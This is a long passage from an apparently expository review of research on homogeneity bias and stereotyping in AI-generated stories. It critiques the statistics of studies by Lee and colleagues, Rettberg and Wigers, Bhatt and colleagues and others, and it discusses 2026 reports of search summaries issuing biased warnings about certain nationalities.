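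Political scientists often face this problem when they study pairs of countries. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) gives the example of a change of leader in one country, which can affect that country's relations with many others at once, and warns against counting each of those effects as an independent event. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) explains that ignoring the overlap typically makes standard errors too small and so produces too many false positives. When *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) corrected published results for the overlap, the standard errors roughly doubled on average, but most of the findings remained significant.

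The correction could be much larger for the ChatGPT texts, but it can be bounded. The 500 answers to each prompt can be split into 250 pairs that share no text and are therefore independent of one another. An average over all 124,750 possible pairs is at least as precise as an average over these 250. With 26 prompts, each ethnic group has 6,500 independent pairs. Given how much the scores vary within each kind of text, the standard error of the gap for African Americans is at most about 0.015, compared with the published 0.00065.

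Even in the worst case, the gap of 0.33 is about 23 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Even the gender gap of 0.037 is about 3.5 standard errors. But with this many texts, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, so the sizes of the gaps are much more informative than the test statistics.

The statistical model also assumes that the gap between ethnic groups is the same in all 13 kinds of text, a weakness that is harder to fix. It does allow some kinds to be more uniform than others overall, which is sensible, since self-introductions tend to share a structure. Lee and colleagues write that they did not expect the gap to vary, and they report no separate results for each kind. If the gap were large in dramatic stories and absent in biographies, the average would not show this. More texts from the same prompts wouldn't help,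 because how far the result extends to other kinds of writing depends on the 13 kinds in the study, not on the millions of pairs.

### Stories about hardship

One reason the texts about minority groups were more alike was a shared theme. When Lee and colleagues read the pilot stories, they noticed that many were about overcoming hardship, with heroes who shatter stereotypes or defy the odds. They labeled each story by hand, and the counts they report imply that 97 of the 100 stories about African American men had this theme, compared with 75 for Asian American men, 62 for Hispanic American men and 16 for White American men.

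The main study used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. The model was set to find 15 topics, and the two most common were both about adversity, with top words such as "resilience", "barrier", "inspire" and "defy". One of these two was the main topic of 42% of the texts about African Americans, 26% about Asian Americans, 19% about Hispanic Americans and 4% about White Americans.

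Stereotyped content could itself make the texts more alike here, since a model that gives two-fifths of a group's members the same kind of life story will produce more similar texts than if it had given them different ones. Lee and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments and a further analysis, none of them planned in advance, to see whether the hardship theme explained the whole gap.

The first experiment added "Don't mention experiencing discrimination, hardship, or adversity" to the same prompts and collected 100 answers to each. The instruction mostly worked, at least on the surface, cutting the share of minority-group texts that contained "adversity" or "barrier" from 25% to 3%. The gap fell from 0.33 to 0.15 for African Americans and from 0.31 to 0.16 for Asian Americans, but rose from 0.18 to 0.30 for Hispanic Americans.

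The hardship theme may account for about half of the gap for African and Asian Americans, but it can't account for the gap for Hispanic Americans. These comparisons are approximate because Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores for the new texts, so a standard deviation isn't exactly the same size in both sets. The model could also have dropped the two words but kept the theme, since a story about someone who "never gave up" would pass the check.

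In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues avoided the theme by asking for 30-word stories about a chef who prepares a special meal for a loved one. None of the 600 stories about minority-group chefs contained either word. The stories about White American chefs were again the most varied. Lee and colleagues report only test statistics and a chart for this experiment, but the statistics imply gaps of about 0.5 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.4 for Asian Americans and 1.0 for Hispanic Americans. These gaps are larger than in the main study, even though every story had the same plot. Perhaps the model kept using the same few dishes for some groups, but the paper doesn't include the stories needed to check this.

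A further analysis looked only at texts whose main topic was adversity. Again, texts about the three minority groups were more alike than texts about White Americans. This evidence is weaker because only about 460 of the 13,000 White American texts had such a topic, compared with more than 5,400 of the African American ones. Those few White American texts may also have been unusual in other ways.

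Lee and colleagues conclude that shared topics explain part of the bias but not all of it, and the chef stories support this well. A less discussed result complicates this conclusion. Contrary to their expectation, the White American texts did not cover the widest range of topics. The five most common topics for each group covered 70% of the White American texts, 68% of the African American texts, 57% of the Asian American texts and 54% of the Hispanic American texts.

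Counting topics measures dispersion, while cosine similarity is closer to perceived similarity, and the two often disagree in studies of people as well. The model covered fewer topics when writing about White Americans than about Asian or Hispanic Americans. The finding that minority groups are "more homogeneous" therefore refers to how similar the texts are in meaning and wording, not how many topics they cover.

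### Is "White American" a fair comparison?

Lee and colleagues print ten randomly chosen pairs of stories about a White American man, and most of the stories are about being White rather than about hardship. Of the 20 stories, 14 mention privilege or diversity. One man wrestles with "the weight of his ancestors' actions", another vows to be an ally in the fight for justice, and several go on journeys and learn empathy.

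Few people would write such stories about a man who just happened to be White. The label probably prompts them, because American writers don't usually mention that someone is White, and a text that does is often about race. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, "privilege" was also among the words that distinguished ChatGPT's White personas, along with more ordinary words such as "hiking", "fishing" and "golf".

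There is some evidence of the same default in CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. In *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of White faces in three sets of images. The corresponding share was significantly lower for the other groups in two of the three sets. White is thus a default only relative to the other groups, as the racial label still scored higher for about half of the White faces or more.

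Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the two prompts may not be comparable, because "African American" is a common phrase and "White American" is much rarer. They argue that this should strengthen their result. A prompt that names White Americans draws on the small part of the training text that mentions Whiteness explicitly, so it should produce a narrower picture than the model would otherwise give. Even so, the White American texts were more varied. If the label makes them too uniform, the true gap is larger than the one in the study.

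The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that an unusual label narrows the output. Such a label could instead make the output more erratic. In one of the 20 stories, the man walks through busy streets with "his white hair a stark contrast" to his surroundings. In another example, from the early version by Lee and colleagues, he wears a white suit. The model seems to have treated "White" as an ordinary color word, which is unlikely to happen with "Hispanic". Misreadings like these add variety to the White American texts without portraying White people as more varied.

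This experiment cannot show which of the two effects is larger. Lee and colleagues suggest that future studies signal identity in other ways, such as with a name like Jane Lopez. Adding a prompt with no ethnic label, such as "an American man", would also help show whether the label "White" makes the texts more or less alike.

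## Does the difference hold under other measures, settings and models?

Two of the researchers who first reported homogeneity bias also raised the most serious challenge to it. In *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lai (2024) signaled identity with first names and measured variety without embeddings. They worried that an embedding model might learn stereotypes from its training text and give higher similarity scores to any text about a minority group. If so, part of the gap that Lee and colleagues found in ChatGPT's texts would come from the embedding model.

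### One-word answers

In February 2024, Lee and Lai had GPT-4 complete sentences with a single word or expression, such as the sport a named person is playing. The sentences covered 18 everyday activities ("situation cues"), including commuting, grooming, exams and telephone calls. The researchers chose 15 first names for each of eight groups (men and women from the same four ethnic groups as before) and collected 50 answers per name, for a total of 6,000 answers for each activity.

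They scored the answers with the probability of differentiation, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of the different answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about each of the two imaginary peoples, for two activities:

| Activity and group | Answers | Probability of differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, Islanders | 70 sailing, 20 swimming, 10 rowing | 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46 |
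| Sport, Mainlanders | 40 football, 30 tennis, 20 running, 10 golf | 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.70 |
| Commuting, Islanders | 50 boat, 30 bicycle, 20 bus | 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62 |
| Commuting, Mainlanders | 90 car, 10 train | 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18 |

The Islanders are more uniform in their sports and the Mainlanders in how they get to work, so neither group is more homogeneous overall. The measure is easy to check because it only requires counting, but it treats all different answers as equally different, so "car" and "automobile" count as two answers, just as "car" and "boat" do.

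GPT-4's answers were about as inconsistent as this example. Compared with answers about African Americans, those about White Americans were more uniform for 8 activities and less uniform for 10. Compared with answers about Hispanic Americans, they were more uniform for 7, less uniform for 9 and similar for 2. Answers about men were more uniform than answers about women for 9 activities, less uniform for 8 and similar for 1. Averaged over all 18 activities, none of the differences was statistically significant. (For Asian Americans, the paper gives a count of 10 to 0 with 8 ties. This must be a mistake, because it also reports that answers about Asian Americans were much more uniform for telephone calls.)

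Lee and Lai then changed one thing at a time to see whether the bias would reappear. With GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original finding, they again found no overall difference. Replacing the names with labels such as "Hispanic American men" made answers about Asian and Hispanic Americans more uniform on average, but not significantly. Only more general prompts, which weren't tied to one activity, produced a consistent gap, with more uniform answers about women than about men.

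Finally, they changed "person" to "individual" in the original prompts. They expected about 83% of the 72 group comparisons to match the original results, but by their test only 7 comparisons did. They concluded that homogeneity bias is "brittle", meaning that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can alter it.

### How much of this is noise?

The published statistics overstate how much the results varied. To estimate the margin of error, Lee and Lai recomputed each group's score 1,000 times, each time with a random redraw of the names. This is standard, but they then appear to have treated the 1,000 recomputed scores as separate observations. The published test statistics and effect sizes are related exactly as they would be if this happened. For grooming, for example, 56.84 × √(2/1000) = 2.54, the effect size in the paper. With a million redraws, even a trivial difference would have looked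 extremely significant, although GPT-4 had produced no new answers.

Dividing these effect sizes by √2 gives each gap in standard errors, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2. African Americans looked most uniform relative to White Americans in grooming, but that gap is only 1.8 standard errors. The commuting gap, where White Americans looked more uniform, is 4.3. Many of the gaps in the 8-to-10 count, in either direction, could therefore be chance, as could many of the mismatches after one word was changed.

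Some reversals are real, though. Answers about women were more uniform by 8 standard errors when the question was about being online, while answers about men were more uniform by 4.4 standard errors when it was about commuting. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also consistently associated White Americans with a wider variety of sports than the other groups, both in the original experiment and in its reruns.

### Is the embedding model to blame?

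Lee and Lai suggest that the earlier findings may have come from the embedding models rather than from ChatGPT. Their experiment can't establish this, because it changed the kind of text as well as the measure. A fair test would apply both measures to the same texts.

Some evidence also goes against the suggestion. The ethnic gaps in ChatGPT's texts appeared with several embedding methods. The pilot used hand labels instead of an embedding model, and its stories about African American men were far more likely to share the theme of hardship than those about White American men.

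These hand labels allow the other measure, probability of differentiation, to be applied to the stories. With "hardship" and "no hardship" as the only categories, it is 0.06 for African American men, 0.27 for White American men, 0.38 for Asian American men and 0.47 for Hispanic American men. African American men are still the most uniform group, but Asian and Hispanic American men now look more varied than White American men. Two categories are very crude, since "no hardship" covers every other plot, but the measure clearly affects the ranking even when the stories stay the same.

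Lee and Lai also offer two explanations in which the embeddings are not at fault. A model might give equally varied facts about two groups but write about one of them more repetitively, which one-word answers can't reveal. Or, when the prompt leaves the topic open, the model might write more often about topics such as sports, where the gap is larger. Under either explanation, both results could be correct. The bias would then be a feature of longer texts and might not extend to every fact a model makes up about a person.

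### Temperature and top-p

The gap might also depend on how much chance enters the model's choice of words. In *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, Lee (2025) varied two settings that control this, temperature and top-p. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable next words, keeping only as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to at least p. If the probabilities after "She grew up in a" are 60% for "small", 30% for "big" and 10% for "quiet", a top-p of 0.8 keeps "small" and "big", while 0.5 keeps only "small".

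Despite the paper's title, Lee tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than GPT-4. Lee showed the model 60 computer-generated faces, half Black and half White, and had it write 50 short stories about each one at every setting. Lee then compared the stories by cosine similarity. The gaps below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means stories about Black people, or women, were more uniform.

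| Setting | Black and White people | Women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 1 (default) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 2 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Top-p 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Top-p 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Top-p 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Top-p 1 (default) | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The gender gap appeared at every setting and the racial gap at all but one, although the racial gap was nearly zero at a temperature of 1.5 and small at a top-p of 0.2.

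The two default rows should differ only by chance, because both use a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1. The gender gap was 0.43 in both, but the racial gap was 0.25 in one and 0.16 in the other. If the published standard errors for the racial gap, about 0.002, were right, a difference this large would be practically impossible, so they are far too small. The reversal at a temperature of 2 is smaller than the difference between the two default runs and may well be due to chance.

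High temperatures also damage the text. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), GPT-4 was already producing nonsense at a temperature of 1.4. If GPT-4o mini broke down in a similar way, its stories at 1.5 and 2 reveal little about how it portrays anyone. In Lee's data, stories about every group became more varied up to a temperature of 1.5, as one would expect, but oddly became more alike again at 2. This might be because the embedding model represents different pieces of gibberish in similar ways.

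Lowering top-p shrinks the racial gap, but it does so by making the stories about everyone more alike. It may also do little to reduce stereotyped content. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of stereotypes in Nepal, the rate of biased completions stayed between 74% and 75% at every top-p tested.

### Names, labels and faces

How a prompt signals identity seems to matter more than these settings. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared how various cues changed models' answers. Black and White cues of the same type changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.98. Different types of cue for the same group had less similar effects, with a correlation of about 0.66. Names barely separated the two groups (a correlation of 0.99), while explicit labels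 separated them somewhat more (0.89). Lee and Lai's use of names may therefore be one reason they found no consistent gap.

Researchers have also used faces to signal a group without naming it, but their results on race conflict. In *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write stories about pictures of people. They reported that the stories were more uniform for subordinate racial and gender groups, especially for faces that raters considered typically Black or feminine. Lee withdrew the paper in November 2024, so this result shouldn't carry much weight.

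The same three researchers and Soyeon Jeon later got the opposite result for race in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025). They showed four models 40 photographs of real people, ten each of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and asked for 50 stories per photograph about "this American person's typical day". In GPT-4 Turbo, BLIP-3 and Llama-3.2, the stories about White people were more uniform than those about Black people, by at least 0.15 standard deviations. The fourth model, Ovis1.6, showed no significant difference.

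All four models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men, by at least 0.19 standard deviations. The stories were also more alike for faces that raters considered more typical of their gender. Three of the models showed no such pattern for race, while Llama-3.2 wrote more varied stories for faces considered more typical of their race.

In the same stories, all four models repeated a familiar stereotype by associating Black people with basketball, even though three of them described Black people in more varied ways than White people.

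The race result may have reversed between the photographs and Lee's computer-generated faces because of the choice of pictures. Each Black face in Lee's set had a White counterpart with similar features and the same expression. The photographs were not matched this way, and with only 20 people of each race, the White people might have happened to look more alike. The difference in prompts may also matter, because a typical day leaves less room for the stories of hardship that made ChatGPT's texts about African Americans so similar. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

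Lee and Jeon (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Represent Darker-Skinned Black Individuals as More Homogeneous*, found that the models' stories about darker-skinned Black people were more uniform than those about lighter-skinned Black people. This comparison can't show whether models portray Black people as more alike than White people, but it suggests that a single "Black" category hides some of the variation within the group.

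### Prompts that name no group

Most users who ask for a story don't specify anyone's race. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with prompts such as one for a short story about "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need". The prompts covered school, work and personal relationships, and half of them paired characters with unequal power, such as a star student and a struggling classmate. In late 2023, the researchers collected 500,000 texts from five models, including ChatGPT running GPT-4.

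Since the prompts didn't mention race, Shieh and colleagues inferred it from the characters' first names. They relied mainly on Florida voter records, in which 27 million people had stated their own race. If 60% of voters with a certain name are White and 40% are Black, a character with that name counts as 0.6 of a White character and 0.4 of a Black one. This works well for totals over thousands of stories, but it is a poor guide to the race of any single character.

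The researchers found that the models often left minority groups out or gave them subordinate roles. Characters from some of these groups were hundreds or thousands of times more likely to appear in a subordinate role than in an empowering one. The texts also repeated stereotypes, such as the "perpetual foreigner" who is never quite seen as American.

This answers part of the objection that persona prompts invite stereotypes, because these prompts didn't specify any group. But Shieh and colleagues didn't measure how similar the stories about each group were, and a model could give minority characters a subordinate role in every story while varying everything else about them.

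### Later models and other languages

*StereoTales* covers much newer models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, though companies have since replaced these too. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and placed the character in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The model chose everything else. With 79 possible attributes, this gave 2,844 stories per model in each of ten languages, or about 650,000 across all models and languages.

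The researchers then looked for attributes that occurred together unusually often. Their measure, called lift, compares how common a trait is in one group with how common it is overall:

lift = (share of the group's characters with the trait) / (share of all characters with the trait)

If 30% of Islander characters are fishers, compared with 10% of all characters, the lift is 3. The researchers kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. They counted an association as harmful if its median human rating was at least 4 out of 5.

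All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All of them linked nonbinary people with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish people with finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The results also depended heavily on the language of the prompt. For a typical model, about half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. English prompts, for instance, produced a link between Latin American immigrants and a lack of education. Other associations, such as the one between poverty and disability, appeared in all ten languages.

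*StereoTales* measures stereotyped associations, not uniformity, and lift can be a poor guide to how alike a group's members are. For example, a trait that rises from 5% to 15% has a lift of 3, even though 85% of the group lacks it. If a trait rises from 50% to 95%, nearly everyone in the group shares it, but its lift is only 1.9 and would miss the cutoff. The researchers released their data, which record each character's attributes in fixed categories, so someone could compute the probability of differentiation for all 23 models.

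The studies that did measure uniformity often changed the model, the prompt and the way of signaling identity all at once, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree.

| Study | Models and cue | Measure | Direction of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5, ethnic labels | Cosine similarity | Minority groups more uniform than White Americans |
| Lee and Jeon, 2025 | Six text models | Sentence similarity | Homogeneity bias present |
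| Lee and Lai, 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, names or labels | Probability of differentiation | No consistent direction for race |
| Lee, 2025 | GPT-4o mini, generated faces | Cosine similarity | Black people more uniform at most settings, women at all |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024, withdrawn | GPT-4V, faces | Uniformity of stories | Subordinate groups more uniform |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | Four image models, photographs | Cosine similarity | White people more uniform in three models, women in all four |
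| Lee and Jeon, 2024 | Image models, skin tone | Uniformity of stories | Darker-skinned Black people more uniform than lighter-skinned |
| Shieh and colleagues, 2024 | Five text models, no group named | Roles and stereotypes | Uniformity not measured |
| *StereoTales*, 2026 | 23 models, ten languages | Lift | Uniformity not measured |

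## What happens when the prompt names a nationality?

When a prompt names a country instead of an American ethnic group, a model may write very similar stories for every country, but with different national symbols. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found this pattern in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that Lee also tested.

### One plot for 236 nationalities

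In January 2025, the two researchers, from the University of Bergen in Norway, sent the model the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They used the same prompt for 236 countries and territories, changing only the nationality, and collected 50 stories for each, or 11,800 in all. They included the word "potential" because without it, the model often summarized existing novels in early tests, and later it usually answered in the country's own language.

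In a typical American story, a woman returns to her small hometown after stressful years in the city. An old friend or neighbor tells her about a problem, such as a drought, a developer, or young people moving away. She organizes a community event, the town recovers its spirit, and she decides to stay.

In one story for Ghana, the young people of a village have forgotten its traditions because of smartphones and "the lure of the city", so the heroine organizes a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. In the Norwegian stories, a girl from a village by a fjord meets a forest spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. The girl usually restores the balance by bringing the community together. Some of the Indian stories start with a heroine who wants to leave her village for an education, but in many of these she comes back.

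The evidence for a single plot comes mostly from reading the stories rather than counting features across them. The stories total almost 20 million words, and Rettberg and Wigers did not read them all. Rettberg read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled many other countries, where she found little new after the first ten stories. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), a later paper on Indian oral traditions, reports that nearly all 11,800 stories share the plot. That claim is reasonable, but it is a guess based on the sample.

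Rettberg and Wigers acknowledge that the prompt may also be partly responsible. Someone asked for "a Norwegian story", with no other instructions, could easily conclude that it should be about Norwegian heritage. A more specific prompt, such as one for a story about a Norwegian dentist, might not produce a story about a festival.

### Pines, trains and olive trees

Stories about the same nationality often share titles and symbols. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 are titled "The Whispering Pines", and 33 have "Whispering" in the title. Of the 50 American titles, 23 begin with "The Last Train", including 14 copies of "The Last Train Home". The Palestinian stories almost always feature an olive tree, and olive trees are also very common in the Israeli stories.

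Rettberg and Wigers argue that these images show most countries as outsiders see them. The model's Norwegian stories have fjords but no salmon farms. Many of the heroines are called Freya, a very rare name in Norway today, and they wander through deep pine forests beside fjords, where such forests seldom grow. The plot doesn't seem very Norwegian either. In the best-known Norwegian folktales, Askeladden ("Ash Lad") leaves home, outwits his opponents, and wins a princess and half the kingdom, but he doesn't go back to revive his village.

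The American plot has a more obvious parallel in films from Hallmark, an American producer of sentimental television movies. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, which found that the heroine returns to her small hometown in 40% of them. The resemblance makes it plausible that the model exports an American plot, but it doesn't prove where the plot came from.

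### Sameness within a country and across countries

The olive trees are a stock image repeated within one nationality's stories, while the plot of a homecoming and a festival recurs across nationalities. Researchers can easily find one kind of repetition and miss the other.

Imagine that a model writes ten stories about each of the two imaginary peoples, the Islanders and the Mainlanders. In all twenty, a woman returns from the city and saves her village by organizing a festival. The Islander stories have fishing boats and the Mainlander stories have apple orchards. The average cosine similarity might come out like this:

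| Pairs of stories | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two Islander stories | 0.90 |
| Two Mainlander stories | 0.90 |
| One Islander and one Mainlander story | 0.86 |

A test for homogeneity bias compares the first two rows and gives a gap of zero. The Marked Words test would pick out "boat" and "orchard" but not "festival", and organizing a festival would have a lift of 1. All these methods measure differences between groups, so they miss whatever the groups share, which here is the entire plot.

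Only the third row hints at a shared plot, since switching to a different people lowers the similarity by just 0.04. But this similarity needs a baseline, because even unrelated stories can score above 0.8, and stories written from the same prompt will always have something in common.

Rettberg and Wigers treat a shared plot as a separate bias, which they call narrative standardisation. It differs from homogeneity bias because no group appears more uniform than another. They worry that if people around the world write with such models, local ways of telling stories will disappear. Their analysis doesn't establish whether stories about some countries are more alike than those about others.

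### Taking out the national words

In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured whether stories share a template. They distinguish two ways to adapt a story to a country. One is to keep the story and swap the details. For example, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice, while Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket practice, and each returns the extra change he got by mistake. The other is to let the place shape the events. Biren becomes a driver in Mumbai, exhausted by the traffic, who turns around on his way home to return a passenger's bag.

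The researchers asked for children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. They collected five stories per prompt from each of five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, for a total of 120,625 stories per model. The analysis had three steps:

1. They trained a classifier to guess the nationality. On GPT-4o mini's stories it scored 0.968 out of 1, compared with 0.005 for random guessing.
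2. They masked the words most closely tied to each nationality, such as names, places and sports, until the classifier did no better than chance. For GPT-4o mini this took 11% of the vocabulary, and for the other models between 9% and 17%.
3. They compared what was left, using the share of four-word sequences that two stories on the same topic have in common (the number found in both stories, divided by the number found in either).

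For GPT-4o mini, the results were:

| Stories compared | Original text | National words masked |
|---|---|---|
| Different nationalities | 1.61% | 2.06% |
| Same nationality | 2.17% | 2.47% |
| First row divided by second | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Masking made stories about different countries more alike, and masking the same number of random words raised the similarity less. The stories also reused whole phrases. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a local name, appeared in stories about all 193 nationalities, and "became a role model" appeared in stories about 192. The boys loved to play baseball in America, cricket in India and hockey in Canada.

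Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert national words into a generic story. The direction of the result is convincing, but calling the generic story a "template" may be too strong when the stories share about 2% of their four-word sequences. However, this measure could understate the similarity, because two stories can have the same plot without sharing any four words in a row.

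The classifier result is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained the classifier on the original stories, where a name like Aarav or Haruto reveals the nationality, so it could classify them without learning anything subtler. It could then fail on the masked stories even if their plots still differed. Some differences evidently did remain, because masked stories about the same nationality were still more alike than masked stories about different ones. Children's stories are also formulaic, and the boy who loves to play something predates language models.

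### "My neighbor is Algerian"

Earlier work looked at single details instead of whole stories. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and two smaller open models, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The prompts covered 110 countries and regions and eight topics: food, clothing, music, musical instruments, exercise, films and shows, and the picture and statue on the neighbor's front door. Each model gave 100 answers for each combination, for a total of 88,000 sentences per model.

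Li and colleagues noticed two patterns in models' answers that set some countries apart, and they treat both as signs of a marked group. A model might answer "traditional Algerian cuisine" instead of naming a dish such as couscous. Or it might name a dish and then explain it in parentheses, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)", which implies that the reader isn't Algerian.

GPT-4's answers about clothing were the most extreme. The verbal marker appeared in nearly 100% of them for Central Asian and South Asian countries and for a group the researchers call "African-Islamic", which runs from Morocco to Zimbabwe. In Mistral's answers, for which the researchers give the fullest breakdown, English-speaking, Nordic and Latin American countries generally had the fewest markers. When the prompt named no nationality, GPT-4 used the verbal marker in 10 of 100 answers about food and in at most one of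 100 about every other topic.

The figure of nearly 100% includes any answer that contains either "traditional" or the name of the culture, so "a Kenyan football shirt" would count as marked even though it isn't traditional.

Li and colleagues also counted how many different items each model named for each country, and found large differences between regions for every topic and model. They interpret a short list as a sign that the model has little information about a country. The researchers counted how often each nationality appears with each topic in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. But in seven of the eight topics, GPT-4 named slightly *fewer* different items for countries with more mentions.

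The number of items is also only a rough guide to uniformity. The researchers left out answers that named nothing specific, such as "traditional Albanian music", so a country can have a short list because the answers about it were vague rather than repetitive. The count also ignores how often each item appears. Suppose 91 of 100 Islanders eat fish stew and the other nine each eat something different, while 100 Mainlanders are split evenly among ten dishes. Both groups have a list of ten dishes, but the probability of differentiation is 0.17 for the Islanders and 0.90 for the Mainlanders.

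GPT-4 and Mistral default to Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. When they described a neighbor whose nationality was not stated, the items they named overlapped most with their answers about those countries.

All of these models are now old. *StereoTales* tested newer ones with prompts in different languages but did not vary the character's nationality. Spanish and Portuguese prompts mostly led to Latin American settings. Models from different companies also tended to give similar responses, and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models.

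### When does local detail become a stock image?

One could reasonably object that a Norwegian story *should* have something Norwegian in it. Norway does have fjords, and Palestinians do grow olives. If a model left such things out, critics could fairly complain that it had erased the country.

Whether repetition is a fault also depends on the task. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) points out that uniform answers are desirable when a question has one correct answer, but not when the aim is to represent a varied population. For example, 100 people who ask for the capital of Norway should all get the same answer, but 100 people who ask for a story about a Norwegian shouldn't all get a character named Freya.

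For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked people in India what they found wrong with stories about their own regions. In the first stage, 24 people read stories by GPT-4, and one concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India." Some of the details they objected to were false, such as a desert at the edge of Jodhpur. Others were real but overused or out of place. One reader said that South Indians don't always drink filter coffee and that many prefer tea. Another wondered why a story kept mentioning jasmine. In a story set in Kerala, the heroine belonged to her school's Kathakali group. Kathakali is a real dance form of the region, but it is too specialized for a casual school activity.

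Even an accurate local detail becomes a stock image when a model keeps using it to signal the country, whatever the region, character or occasion, and more often than it would come up in real life. One Palestinian story about an olive harvest is fine, but if nearly all of 50 stories depend on an olive tree, the tree has become a stock image, even though it is plausible in each story. Likewise, a single Asian hero who practices martial arts doesn't show that martial arts are a stock image. Swapping the detail is a useful further check. The olive tree is decoration if an apple tree could replace it without anything else in the story having to change.

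The remedy isn't necessarily less detail, because whether the details fit seems to matter more than how many there are. In the second stage of *TALES*, 108 people from 71 places in India marked errors and clichés in 540 stories by six models and rated each story's relatability from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most local items, about 87 per story, and had the highest average rating, 4.1. It also got the fewest of those items wrong. GPT-4.1 used about 76 items per story and Llama 3.3 only 46, but their ratings were almost the same, at 3.2 and 3.3. However, the models also differed in how well they wrote, especially in Indian languages, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of local detail.

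Bhagat and colleagues found at least one problem in 88% of the stories. That figure includes spelling mistakes and gaps in logic, such as a school bus conductor who sells tickets, so it isn't a rate of stereotyping.

### Answers that are not flattering

The stories about festivals are sentimental, and their clichés are mostly benign. Bhatt and colleagues compared their words for each nationality with a list of known stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. Among the 61 countries with a match, the matching words were on average neutral or inoffensive for 42 and offensive for 19. Most of those 19 countries are in Africa and West Asia. The evidence for individual countries is limited. For GPT-4o mini, the ten highest average offensiveness scores are all multiples of one third, as they would be if each came from a single word rated by three people.

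Everyday products have given much harsher answers. In August 2026, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of herself typing "I'm alone with an Italian" into Google in French. The AI summary above the search results recommended enjoying the Italian charm and trusting her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the second sentence of the summary gave the numbers to call or text if she was in danger.

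In *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, Saliou (2026) repeated and extended this test on Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for the French technology outlet Next. To varying degrees, all three treated the Western nationalities she tested more favorably than several African ones. All three also presented *gitans*, a French word for Roma people, as dangerous. In *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, Hajdari (2026) reports that only Gemini reacted this way to the bare statement. ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers once Next rephrased it as a direct question.

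Google had already admitted on August 20, after similar complaints, that such results were "not what they should be". By August 26 the same prompts produced different answers, according to a HuffPost report that Hajdari cites. But *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* (Capoccia, 2026) describes tests in Italian on August 26 and 27 that still produced warnings. The Italian fact-checking site Facta tried about 45 nationalities in Google's search summaries. Prompts about a woman alone with a Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian or Albanian man all returned the same message with two emergency numbers. If the man was German or Norwegian, the summary might suggest being open and friendly.

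The pattern wasn't consistent. Facta also got warnings about a Christian and a white person, but not about a Muslim or a Black person. Some users had posted English summaries that warned them about Indian and Chinese people, but Facta's tests in Italian produced no warnings about either group. When Facta reversed the sexes and asked about a man alone with a woman, only the prompt about an Albanian woman produced a warning.

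These tests show that widely used products can produce hostile stereotypes as well as compliments. They are much weaker evidence about uniformity. Five nationalities received the same warning in Italian, but that doesn't show how much the answers about any one nationality vary.

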